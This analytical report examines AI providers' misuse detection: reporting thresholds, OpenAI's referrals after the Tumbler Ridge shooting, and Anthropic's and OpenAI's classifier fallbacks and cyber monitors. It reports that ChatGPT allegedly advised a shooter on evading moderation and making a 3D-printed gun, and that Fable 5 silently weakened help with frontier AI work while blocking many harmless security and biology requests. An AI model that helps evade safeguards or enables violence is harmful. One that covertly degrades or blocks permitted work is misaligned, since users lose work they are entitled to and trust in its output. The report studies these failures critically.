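Apple tested its hash on 100 million ordinary photographs and got three false matches. It then cautiously assumed a false-match rate of one in a million. That is only 33 times the measured rate, though Apple called the margin two orders of magnitude. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion.

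The promise is easy to check if errors are independent. For a library of n photographs and an error rate p, the expected number of false matches is λ = np, and

P(at least 30 false matches) ≈ sum over k ≥ 30 of e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

| Photographs in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3 in 10^63 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 10^33 |
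| 5.8 million | 5.8 | 99.7% | 1 in a trillion |

Apple's claim therefore holds for any library of up to about 5.8 million photographs. Apple found no false matches among 500,000 pornographic pictures, but the true rate for such pictures could still be six in a million, six times the worst case Apple assumed. Even at that rate, a library of a million such pictures would pass the threshold by accident only about once in 400 billion times.

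But one person's photographs are not independent of each other. Open Privacy, a research group that analysed Apple's figures, notes that the public knew almost nothing about the test photographs, and that a general-purpose hash may not treat all kinds of image alike. Suppose a wildlife photographer has 100,000 pictures in 2,000 series of 50 nearly identical frames. A perceptual hash is designed to give near-copies the same result, so if one frame falsely matches, the other 49 probably will too, and that one series would be enough to pass the threshold. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the chance of this happening is 2,000 in a million, or 1 in 500. If each frame in such a series had only a 50% chance of matching, the chance would still be about 1 in 2,500.

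Changing the assumption about independence raises the risk by a factor of about 10^60, even though each photograph is as likely to be misjudged as before. Using the rate Apple actually measured would lower the chance only to about 1 in 17,000. The photographer's main protections are the second hash and the reviewer, who would see that the 50 pictures are of a heron.

The threshold can also miss accounts with fewer images. Amazon Photos reported 3,069 accounts in 2025, with an average of seven reported images each, and at most 633 of them could have had 30 or more reported images. A threshold of 30 might have missed the other four-fifths, though some of those accounts may have held more images than Amazon reported.

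### Thirty flags in a chat

An AI company might copy Apple's rule and ignore an account until a misuse classifier had flagged it 30 times. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent messages on average, someone who sends 3,000 messages a year can expect 0.3 false flags, and the chance of reaching 30 is again practically zero. The chance can be much higher for a user who restores antique firearms and talks to the chatbot about little else. If the weapons classifier wrongly flags 1% of this person's 3,000 messages, the expected number of false flags is 30, and the chance of reaching the threshold within a year is 52%. If it flags 2%, the user is almost certain to reach the threshold.

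If 1 in 1,000 accounts on a service with 100 million belonged to such hobbyists, there would be 100,000 of them. About 52,000 would pass the threshold each year, five times the number of malicious accounts in the first worked example. The company might never notice this from its average error rate, because the hobbyists would raise it by only about 0.001 percentage points.

Apple's other checks are more useful to copy than its match threshold, because repeated flags triggered by the same hobby add little evidence. But a human reviewer would find a chat harder to judge than a photo of a heron, because the text may not reveal what the user intends to do with a working gun.

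### Whether the duty to report produces weak reports

The law gives companies a reason to report too much. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $600,000, or $850,000 for the largest providers, according to the amendments listed by Counsel Stack. Suppose a company that withholds a genuine report has a 1% chance of a $600,000 fine, an expected cost of $6,000, and that sending a mistaken report costs it $20. The company would then save money by reporting anything with more than a 0.33% chance of being genuine. The police would want a much higher threshold because they pay for the wasted investigations.

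Meta made a similar argument at a trial in New Mexico, where state officials called many of its tips "trash". Its head of child safety policy blamed federal law for the over-reporting, according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*. Meta had an obvious interest in blaming the law, but there is some evidence that a legal duty increases reporting. The same 2024 legislation made it compulsory to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new total more realistic, but it also found problems with the quality of nearly 1.2 million of Meta's enticement and trafficking reports, many of which the police could not pursue.

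That finding comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. The complaints about four of them describe different ways a report can fail.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Usefulness to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None actionable, since none gave a location or suspect |
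| Snapchat | 752,000 | Over 80% of those with police feedback not actionable |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% not actionable at first, for lack of user information |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% gave any location |

These figures measure usefulness, not accuracy. X.AI's reports may have been right about the images, and the company later resubmitted them with the missing details. Snapchat's percentage covers only the reports that police commented on, and officers may comment more often on bad ones. The law contributes to incomplete reports by leaving their contents to the provider's "sole discretion", so a company can meet its duty without including enough information for the police to find anyone.

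An unchecked report can also slow an investigation, even when it is correct. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported based on hash matches, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

Still, the duty to report doesn't fully explain the poor reports. No law required Amazon to choose a loose threshold, or TikTok and Discord to send NCMEC material that had nothing to do with children. After the Senate committee wrote to the companies in April 2026, several improved their reports without any change in the law. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon was having people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and Meta had changed its process to ensure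 that reports met the legal threshold. OpenAI's policy paper likewise recommends human review before a report and warns against "automated or low-confidence reporting".

Weak reports could delay the police in reaching a child. In 2025 NCMEC identified about 53,000 of 21.3 million reports, or 1 in 400, as urgent. Its staff found some of these by reading the chats and files.

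## Reporting users to the police: OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

US federal law requires providers to report sexual images of children but lets them choose whether to report a user who seems to be planning a killing. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages, but it allows disclosure if a company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for a referral, which means giving a user's details to the police without being asked.

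In June 2025 OpenAI decided that one ChatGPT account fell below its threshold for reporting a user to the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

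The user had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, and employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. If the allegation is true, the people who knew the evidence best thought it was strong enough to contact the police, and a better-worded threshold might not have changed the outcome.

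On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The public learned about the earlier ban only after the attack, through reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave that account to the police.

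In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### What changed in the referral rule

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria for referring users to the police. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be about to commit violence even without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

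OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the whole process. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

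Both versions use the words "imminent" and "credible", but the evidence that can satisfy them has changed. In June 2025 reviewers looked for planning, and now they look for risk, which they can infer from a user's state of mind or growing fixation on violence even if the user never describes a plan. This seems sensible, because someone can be obviously dangerous without saying when or where they would attack.

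It is less clear what OpenAI now means by "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. If OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today, it must either interpret the word much more loosely or see signs in those chats that the reviewers missed.

O'Leary's assurance is also hard to test, because OpenAI gave it when it already knew what the user had done. Anyone who reads her chats with that knowledge will find them more alarming. OpenAI could run a fairer test by removing her name, mixing her chats with those of other users it had banned over violence, and having reviewers who didn't know the case apply the new criteria. The criteria would look good if the reviewers referred her and only a few of the others, but not if they referred nearly everyone.

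The letter also does not say whether OpenAI reviewed its old bans. O'Leary says the company began working with experts on the criteria several months earlier, so it may have started to relax them before the attack. A company that relaxes its criteria can apply the new ones to accounts it has already closed. OpenAI commits to several improvements in the letter, but not to a review of old cases.

### A ban that did not keep the user out

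OpenAI failed to call the police, and it also failed to enforce its ban. The user continued on another account, and the company's system for spotting banned users who return didn't detect her.

In court filings, the victims' families say updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI denies this and points out that, after several cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's summary of the filing. These exchanges were presumably on the second account, since they came months after the June ban.

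OpenAI also defends the model's behaviour by saying that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But the refusals also show that she repeatedly asked for things the model wouldn't provide, and a system that counted them might have alerted a reviewer. How strong a warning they were depends on what she asked for and when, and the reported totals don't separate refusals before the ban from those after it. Mother Jones reported, as IT之家 also notes, that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

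Fixing one of the two failures would not have fixed the other. A fully effective ban would have stopped ChatGPT from helping her, but it wouldn't have warned anyone, and she could have used another company's chatbot. Banning a spam network can end the abuse because the network depends on the model. But a person can plan a shooting without a chatbot, so a ban may leave the danger unchanged while the company can no longer see signs of it.

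But if OpenAI had connected the second account to the first, its reviewers could have reconsidered a referral with several more months of evidence. Opening a new account proves little by itself, since many banned users simply want to keep using the chatbot. Returning to the same violent subject after a ban would be more informative, because a user who had only been curious or writing fiction would have a reason to avoid it.

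O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, and the April policy says OpenAI aims to ban a violent user's other accounts and stop new ones. It would make sense for OpenAI to have a person reconsider whether to refer a returning user to the police each time the system finds one, instead of only closing the new account.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company also promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and updates will follow every six months.

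At that pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. Its mandatory reports about child abuse outnumber these referrals by about 300 to 1. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data, which governments make when lives are at stake. In the following quarter, it volunteered information about possible violence at about 14 times that rate.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how much is missing from the announcement. OpenAI didn't say

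- how many users or conversations the referrals came from
- which countries or agencies received them
- how many concerned a specific person and how many a wider plot
- how many led to an arrest or a charge
- how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Nobody outside the company can tell how far the looser criteria increased the number of referrals without an earlier figure for comparison. Calculating the precision of the referrals would also require data on their outcomes. OpenAI has committed to including "relevant data" in the new report to support its findings, but no particular figures.

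The most useful addition would be separate counts of the accounts flagged for violence, reviewed by staff, escalated, banned and referred to the police. OpenAI would also need to ask the police what they found after each referral. A count of arrests would not be enough, because the police can arrest an innocent person, as may have happened in the Brazilian case below.

OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, OpenAI supported this with links to two news reports, one about a farmer in Brazil and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

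### The stalking case in Florida

The Florida report apparently concerns a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes his case, based on court records and reporting by USA Today. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He wrote about his ex-girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and murder her and then kill himself. He told ChatGPT he would kill her by the end of the month.

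According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he planned to wait for her in a gym car park and shoot her if she rejected him. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening the woman's family. A deputy who read the messages thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Officers then visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them he was jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. He had kept contacting her since, from new numbers created with different apps, and she had saved screenshots of many of the messages.

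The police arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three. Under his plea agreement he avoided prison and a felony conviction on his record, and the court put him on probation for eight years, with electronic monitoring for two.

The referral looks justified. The police didn't have to rely on the chats, because the woman and her screenshots gave them separate evidence. If he had been writing fiction, she would have had no such messages to show them. The plea establishes that she was in real trouble before anyone contacted her, though not that he would have killed her.

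However, his case is weak evidence about the new referral criteria. He named a target, a method and a deadline, so it would probably have met the old criteria too.

The warning may also have come too late. If he set his deadline in March, as 박's account suggests, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages. The published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI found the threats late or the FBI took time to pass them on. Either way, a rule about reporting imminent danger does little good if the warning arrives after the attacker has had time to act.

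### The farmer in Brazil

The other case is less clear. Rijo summarises a report by the Kyrgyz news site open.kg, which cites the BBC. Police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

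The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's answers.

The summary doesn't mention any evidence from outside the chats, though the investigators may have some. The referral may have saved a child's life if the man was planning to kill his son, but if he wasn't, it led to an innocent man being held for nearly two months and separated from his son. OpenAI can't yet know which, so it was premature to cite his case as a sign that referrals disrupt plots.

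The lawyer's complaint deserves attention because the sheriff's office in Florida also received only the user's side. The meaning of a message such as "I would do it at night" depends on whether the user raised the subject or ChatGPT had asked how a character in a story would commit the crime. ChatGPT's replies could also show whether it encouraged him. OpenAI may have reasons for sending less, such as limiting what it discloses, but it also has an interest in keeping its model's words out of a criminal file. For a serious accusation, the police should be able to see the whole exchange.

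### A thousand false flags for each true one

Both men were among a few hundred people whom OpenAI selected from a huge number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, 1,000 of whom will carry out an attack, and a classifier flags 99% of those future attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 990 future attackers and wrongly flags 999,999 other people, so about 0.1% of flagged users are future attackers.

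A real classifier would probably be worse than the one in this example, because it can use only what people write, and many attackers will never mention their plans to a chatbot.

Human reviewers therefore have to do most of the filtering. Reviewing the million flags at 20 minutes each would take about 334,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people. A company as large as OpenAI could afford that, but accuracy is a harder problem. The table shows how much the results depend on the number of harmless users reviewers refer, assuming they also correctly refer 90% of the flagged attackers, or 891 people.

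| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer | Mistaken referrals | Correct referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 891 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 891 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 891 | 90% |

Reviewers who correctly clear 99% of the harmless users the classifier flags would still send the police to 11 innocent people for every attacker. They would have to clear 99.9% for about half the referrals to be correct. These users are also the hardest to clear, because the classifier has already removed everyone whose messages look innocent. Reviewers would be reading horror stories, revenge fantasies and messages from people who are furious with a former partner but will never harm them.

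OpenAI's pace of about 800 referrals a year is close to the total in the bottom row, but its reviewers could be less accurate than the ones in that row. If only 5% of its referrals were correct, it would find 40 of the 1,000 attackers.

The result also depends on what OpenAI is trying to prevent. The Florida and Brazil cases involved threats against a former partner and a child, and such violence is much more common than school shootings. If 50,000 of the billion users would seriously hurt someone, the same classifier's flags would be right about 4.7% of the time instead of 0.1%. That is still far too low for a police report, but reviewers would start with odds about 50 times better.

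Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. If the police visit someone who then does nothing violent, the visit may have prevented an attack, or perhaps no attack would have happened anyway. The company would learn more from cases where officers found a weapon, a written plan or a frightened victim, or found that the user was writing a novel.

### Why one attack cannot show where the threshold should be

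To judge whether OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was too high, we would need to know how many similar accounts it had closed without telling them, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. The threshold naturally seems too high to people who know that one user went on to kill eight people, but the Tumbler Ridge attack doesn't show how many such accounts there were. If there were 20 in 2025 and one belonged to a future killer, a rule that referred them all would be right 5% of the time. If there were 20,000, it would be right 0.005% of the time and would send officers to 19,999 people who were not future killers.

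OpenAI could learn about its misses by checking, after each serious attack, whether the attacker had an account and how reviewers had handled it. It did something like this when it found the second account. But such checks start with attackers, so they don't measure the harm from needless referrals and can only suggest that the threshold for referral should be lower.

The severity of an attack does matter. Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and the police would prevent half the attacks they hear about. On average, reporting a real attacker then does 5,000 times as much good as reporting a harmless user does harm. By the earlier rule, reporting a user is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.02%.

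In the example, a raw flag already means a 0.1% chance, so under the rule, taken literally, OpenAI would send the police a million names without any human review. The rule fails here because it treats each referral separately. The police can't investigate a million people properly, so each additional name makes them less likely to stop any one attack and reduces the harm each referral prevents. Police already face this problem with unusable tips about child abuse. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many leads the police can follow up and how gently they can do it, neither of which a company can work out from its own data.

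### The case for reporting sooner

British Columbia's government has argued most forcefully for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. Eby said after the attack that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. The province's lawsuit seeks damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

The best argument on this side is that a referral is only a request for someone else to look. The company sees a user's messages, while the police may know about a gun licence, an earlier emergency call or a complaint from a neighbour. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 1% chance that a user will attack someone. If the police then find a record that is 100 times as common among attackers as among other people with similar messages, the probability rises to about 50%, which neither OpenAI nor the police could have worked out alone. In Florida,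 too, the decisive evidence was on the victim's phone, where OpenAI couldn't see it.

Requiring the company to be fairly sure by itself before it reports a user wastes this advantage. It also makes the company responsible for judging how dangerous the user is, which police and mental health services do more often and with more information.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the killings in Tumbler Ridge. The police would have received it eight months before the attack, and might have spoken to the user and found no grounds to do more. But they would have had the chance to investigate and to connect the warning with anything that happened later.

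### The case for caution

Privacy is the main objection. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, has posted an Epoch Times article about Bill C-34, Canada's proposed online safety law. The article objects to chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police, and argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies a strong incentive to do more than the law requires. Mandatory reporting of child abuse supports this concern, because the threat of fines encourages over-reporting there. O'Leary also presents referrals as a choice between privacy and public safety, so OpenAI accepts that the objection has some weight.

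A mistaken police visit can endanger someone as well as invade their privacy. Officers who expect a would-be killer may arrive armed, and the person may be confused, frightened or suicidal. The danger varies by country, and OpenAI has users almost everywhere. A referral that leads to a conversation on the doorstep in one country could lead to weeks in a cell in another, so a single worldwide threshold for referrals can't be right for all of them.

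A lower threshold could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of harming their own children. They are horrified by these thoughts and typically don't act on them, but a classifier could easily flag their messages. If they expect a chatbot to report them, they may tell nobody and miss any advice it would have given them to seek help. Dangerous people may also stop using the chatbot. OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge user nearly stopped using ChatGPT once its answers became more cautious, which is weak evidence for this. One user's reaction doesn't show how others would respond to the threat of a police visit, but it suggests that a stricter chatbot can drive away the people its operator most needs to notice.

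These arguments count most against reporting people on weaker evidence, and less against OpenAI's decision to stop expecting a stated target, method and date. A company can accept different kinds of evidence and still require that the evidence as a whole be strong, for example by having two trained reviewers read the complete conversation and agree. It could relax that standard in places where a specialist crisis team, rather than armed officers, would make the first visit.

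### Whether courts will create a duty to warn

The lawsuits could lead courts to impose a duty that legislators have not. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases brought by victims and families. The company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

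In California, where the cases are being heard, that duty goes back to the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which concerned a student who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did so. The comparison with therapists is limited, because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge risk and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and mostly knows them through text. But the company can't say that it had no chance to notice, because its reviewers had read this user's messages and considered this question.

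The therapist's rule might not have covered this case even if a court applied it to OpenAI. The rule protects identifiable victims, and a user who describes shootings without naming anyone may not threaten an identifiable person. OpenAI's policy now goes further and allows a referral even when the user hasn't mentioned a target.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging that order (Canadian Press, October 2026). But in early December the US judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that the parts of the court papers containing the chats could be published with only narrow redactions. Outsiders may now be able to judge how alarming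 the messages were, though they still won't have similar accounts to compare them with.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman allegedly killed two people and injured six. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege ChatGPT gave the suspect tactical advice, and have demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. In a civil case over the same attack, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

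### What European and Canadian legislators require

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those that already have, and a suspicion is enough to trigger it, which is a much lower standard than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI requires. It is unclear whether private chats count as hosting. If they do, OpenAI may have to report some European users whom it would not report elsewhere.

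Canada's government chose disclosure instead of a duty to report. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. The bill wouldn't require the company to tell the police or, according to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, to search for harmful content.

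Companies would, however, have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. They would also have to report how many times they did so, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances. The published version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

This would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's announcement, such as which agencies received its referrals. It would not allow anyone to calculate an error rate, because the bill doesn't require disclosure of how many users staff reviewed and cleared, or what the police found. The commission could learn more if the government used its power to add to the list by regulation. The bill also lets the government require further measures for users who express an intention to kill. That power might be broad enough to create a duty to report later without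 a new act of Parliament.

Supporters and critics both find the bill incomplete. Sharma said the law couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what British Columbia wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect depends on the details, in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's legal review, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

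The bill is not yet law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee. If the committee adds a duty to report planned violence, it will have to choose between a suspicion standard like Europe's and an imminent-risk standard like OpenAI's before OpenAI publishes its first safety report.

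## Weaker models, identity checks and other measures short of a ban

Most suspicion is too weak to justify a ban, let alone a police report. In the first worked example, a flagged account had only a 0.9% chance of being malicious. But a provider that waits until it is sure lets real offenders carry on. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced measures for cases in between. The companies answer some requests with a weaker model, ask some users to prove who they are, or withhold certain abilities for a few days. Wrongly applying one of these measures does less damage than a wrongful ban, but they affect far more innocent people.

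### Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that separate classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the interface notifies the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback and considers it a far better experience than a refusal.

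A fallback is a decision about a request, and the company can make it without concluding anything about the user, who may not have written the text that caused it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page might trigger a fallback because of what the page contains. Losing one answer from the stronger model does the user little harm, but a mark against their account would be unfair.

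The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same classifier may then fire again because the original request is still there. Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has produced any output, saying that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. The categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often, though the company publishes neither rate.

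Anthropic sets these classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that fewer harmful requests would get through. The classifiers initially blocked almost everything in biology.

### How many people the fallback affects

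Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is an upper limit on the total disruption. It includes the requests that Anthropic was right to block, as The Hacker News (2026) explains, so a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US was wrong to treat it as a false positive rate.

An average also doesn't show whose work is disrupted. Suppose security and biology professionals account for 4% of all sessions but half of all fallbacks, and the overall rate is 5%. Then 62.5% of their sessions involve a fallback, compared with 2.6% of everyone else's. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security-testing company CovertSwarm, says that most office workers would hardly notice the 5%, but that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". The practitioner in SecurityBrief's article found that ordinary defensive terms, such as the standard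 catalogue numbers for known software flaws, often triggered the fallback.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. So about 85 of every 100 fallbacks under the old classifier were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. If the new classifier catches everything it should, at most 15 were for requests Anthropic still wanted to block. Many of those 15 probably came from legitimate researchers, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause fallbacks, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research. The share of fallbacks that involved a malicious user must therefore have been much smaller than 15%.

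Accuracy has not improved everywhere. A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in June flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than its predecessor did. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a detector on Opus 5 that reads the model's internal signals on every request and passes only suspicious requests to a second stage.

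Anthropic is also starting to consider who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. If two users send the same request and only the less trusted one gets the weaker model, the fallback is partly a judgement about the person. A mistake in the trust signals would then affect the same user repeatedly.

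### Silent downgrades

Anthropic originally did not tell users when Fable 5 limited its help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed this policy, saying the model would "limit effectiveness" for such requests, as Willison quotes it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the protests that followed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should itself stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access.

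The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software connecting to Claude would receive a reason. It kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries catch up in AI. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

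A hidden downgrade can do more harm than an open refusal. A researcher who receives deliberately weakened code may conclude that the idea behind it doesn't work. Someone comparing AI models will record a false result. Because these users don't know about the downgrade, they don't complain, and the company misses reports that would show where its classifier goes wrong.

Anthropic's argument for secrecy, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, was that visible safeguards are easier to work around. Keeping them robust, it said, would mean flagging more innocent users by mistake until the classifiers improved. The change still seems right, because someone who can see a mistaken fallback can report it or use another tool.

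### OpenAI's monitor and its measured precision

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having high capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this capability but couldn't rule it out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out text related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous it is.

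OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. It also keeps a record of strikes against each account, and experts review some high-risk cases. OpenAI may warn the user, restrict access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

The system card also reports the monitor's measured precision, which providers seldom publish. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts, and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. It caught 88.8% of dangerous answers from the model, and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to miss fewer dangerous prompts and answers.

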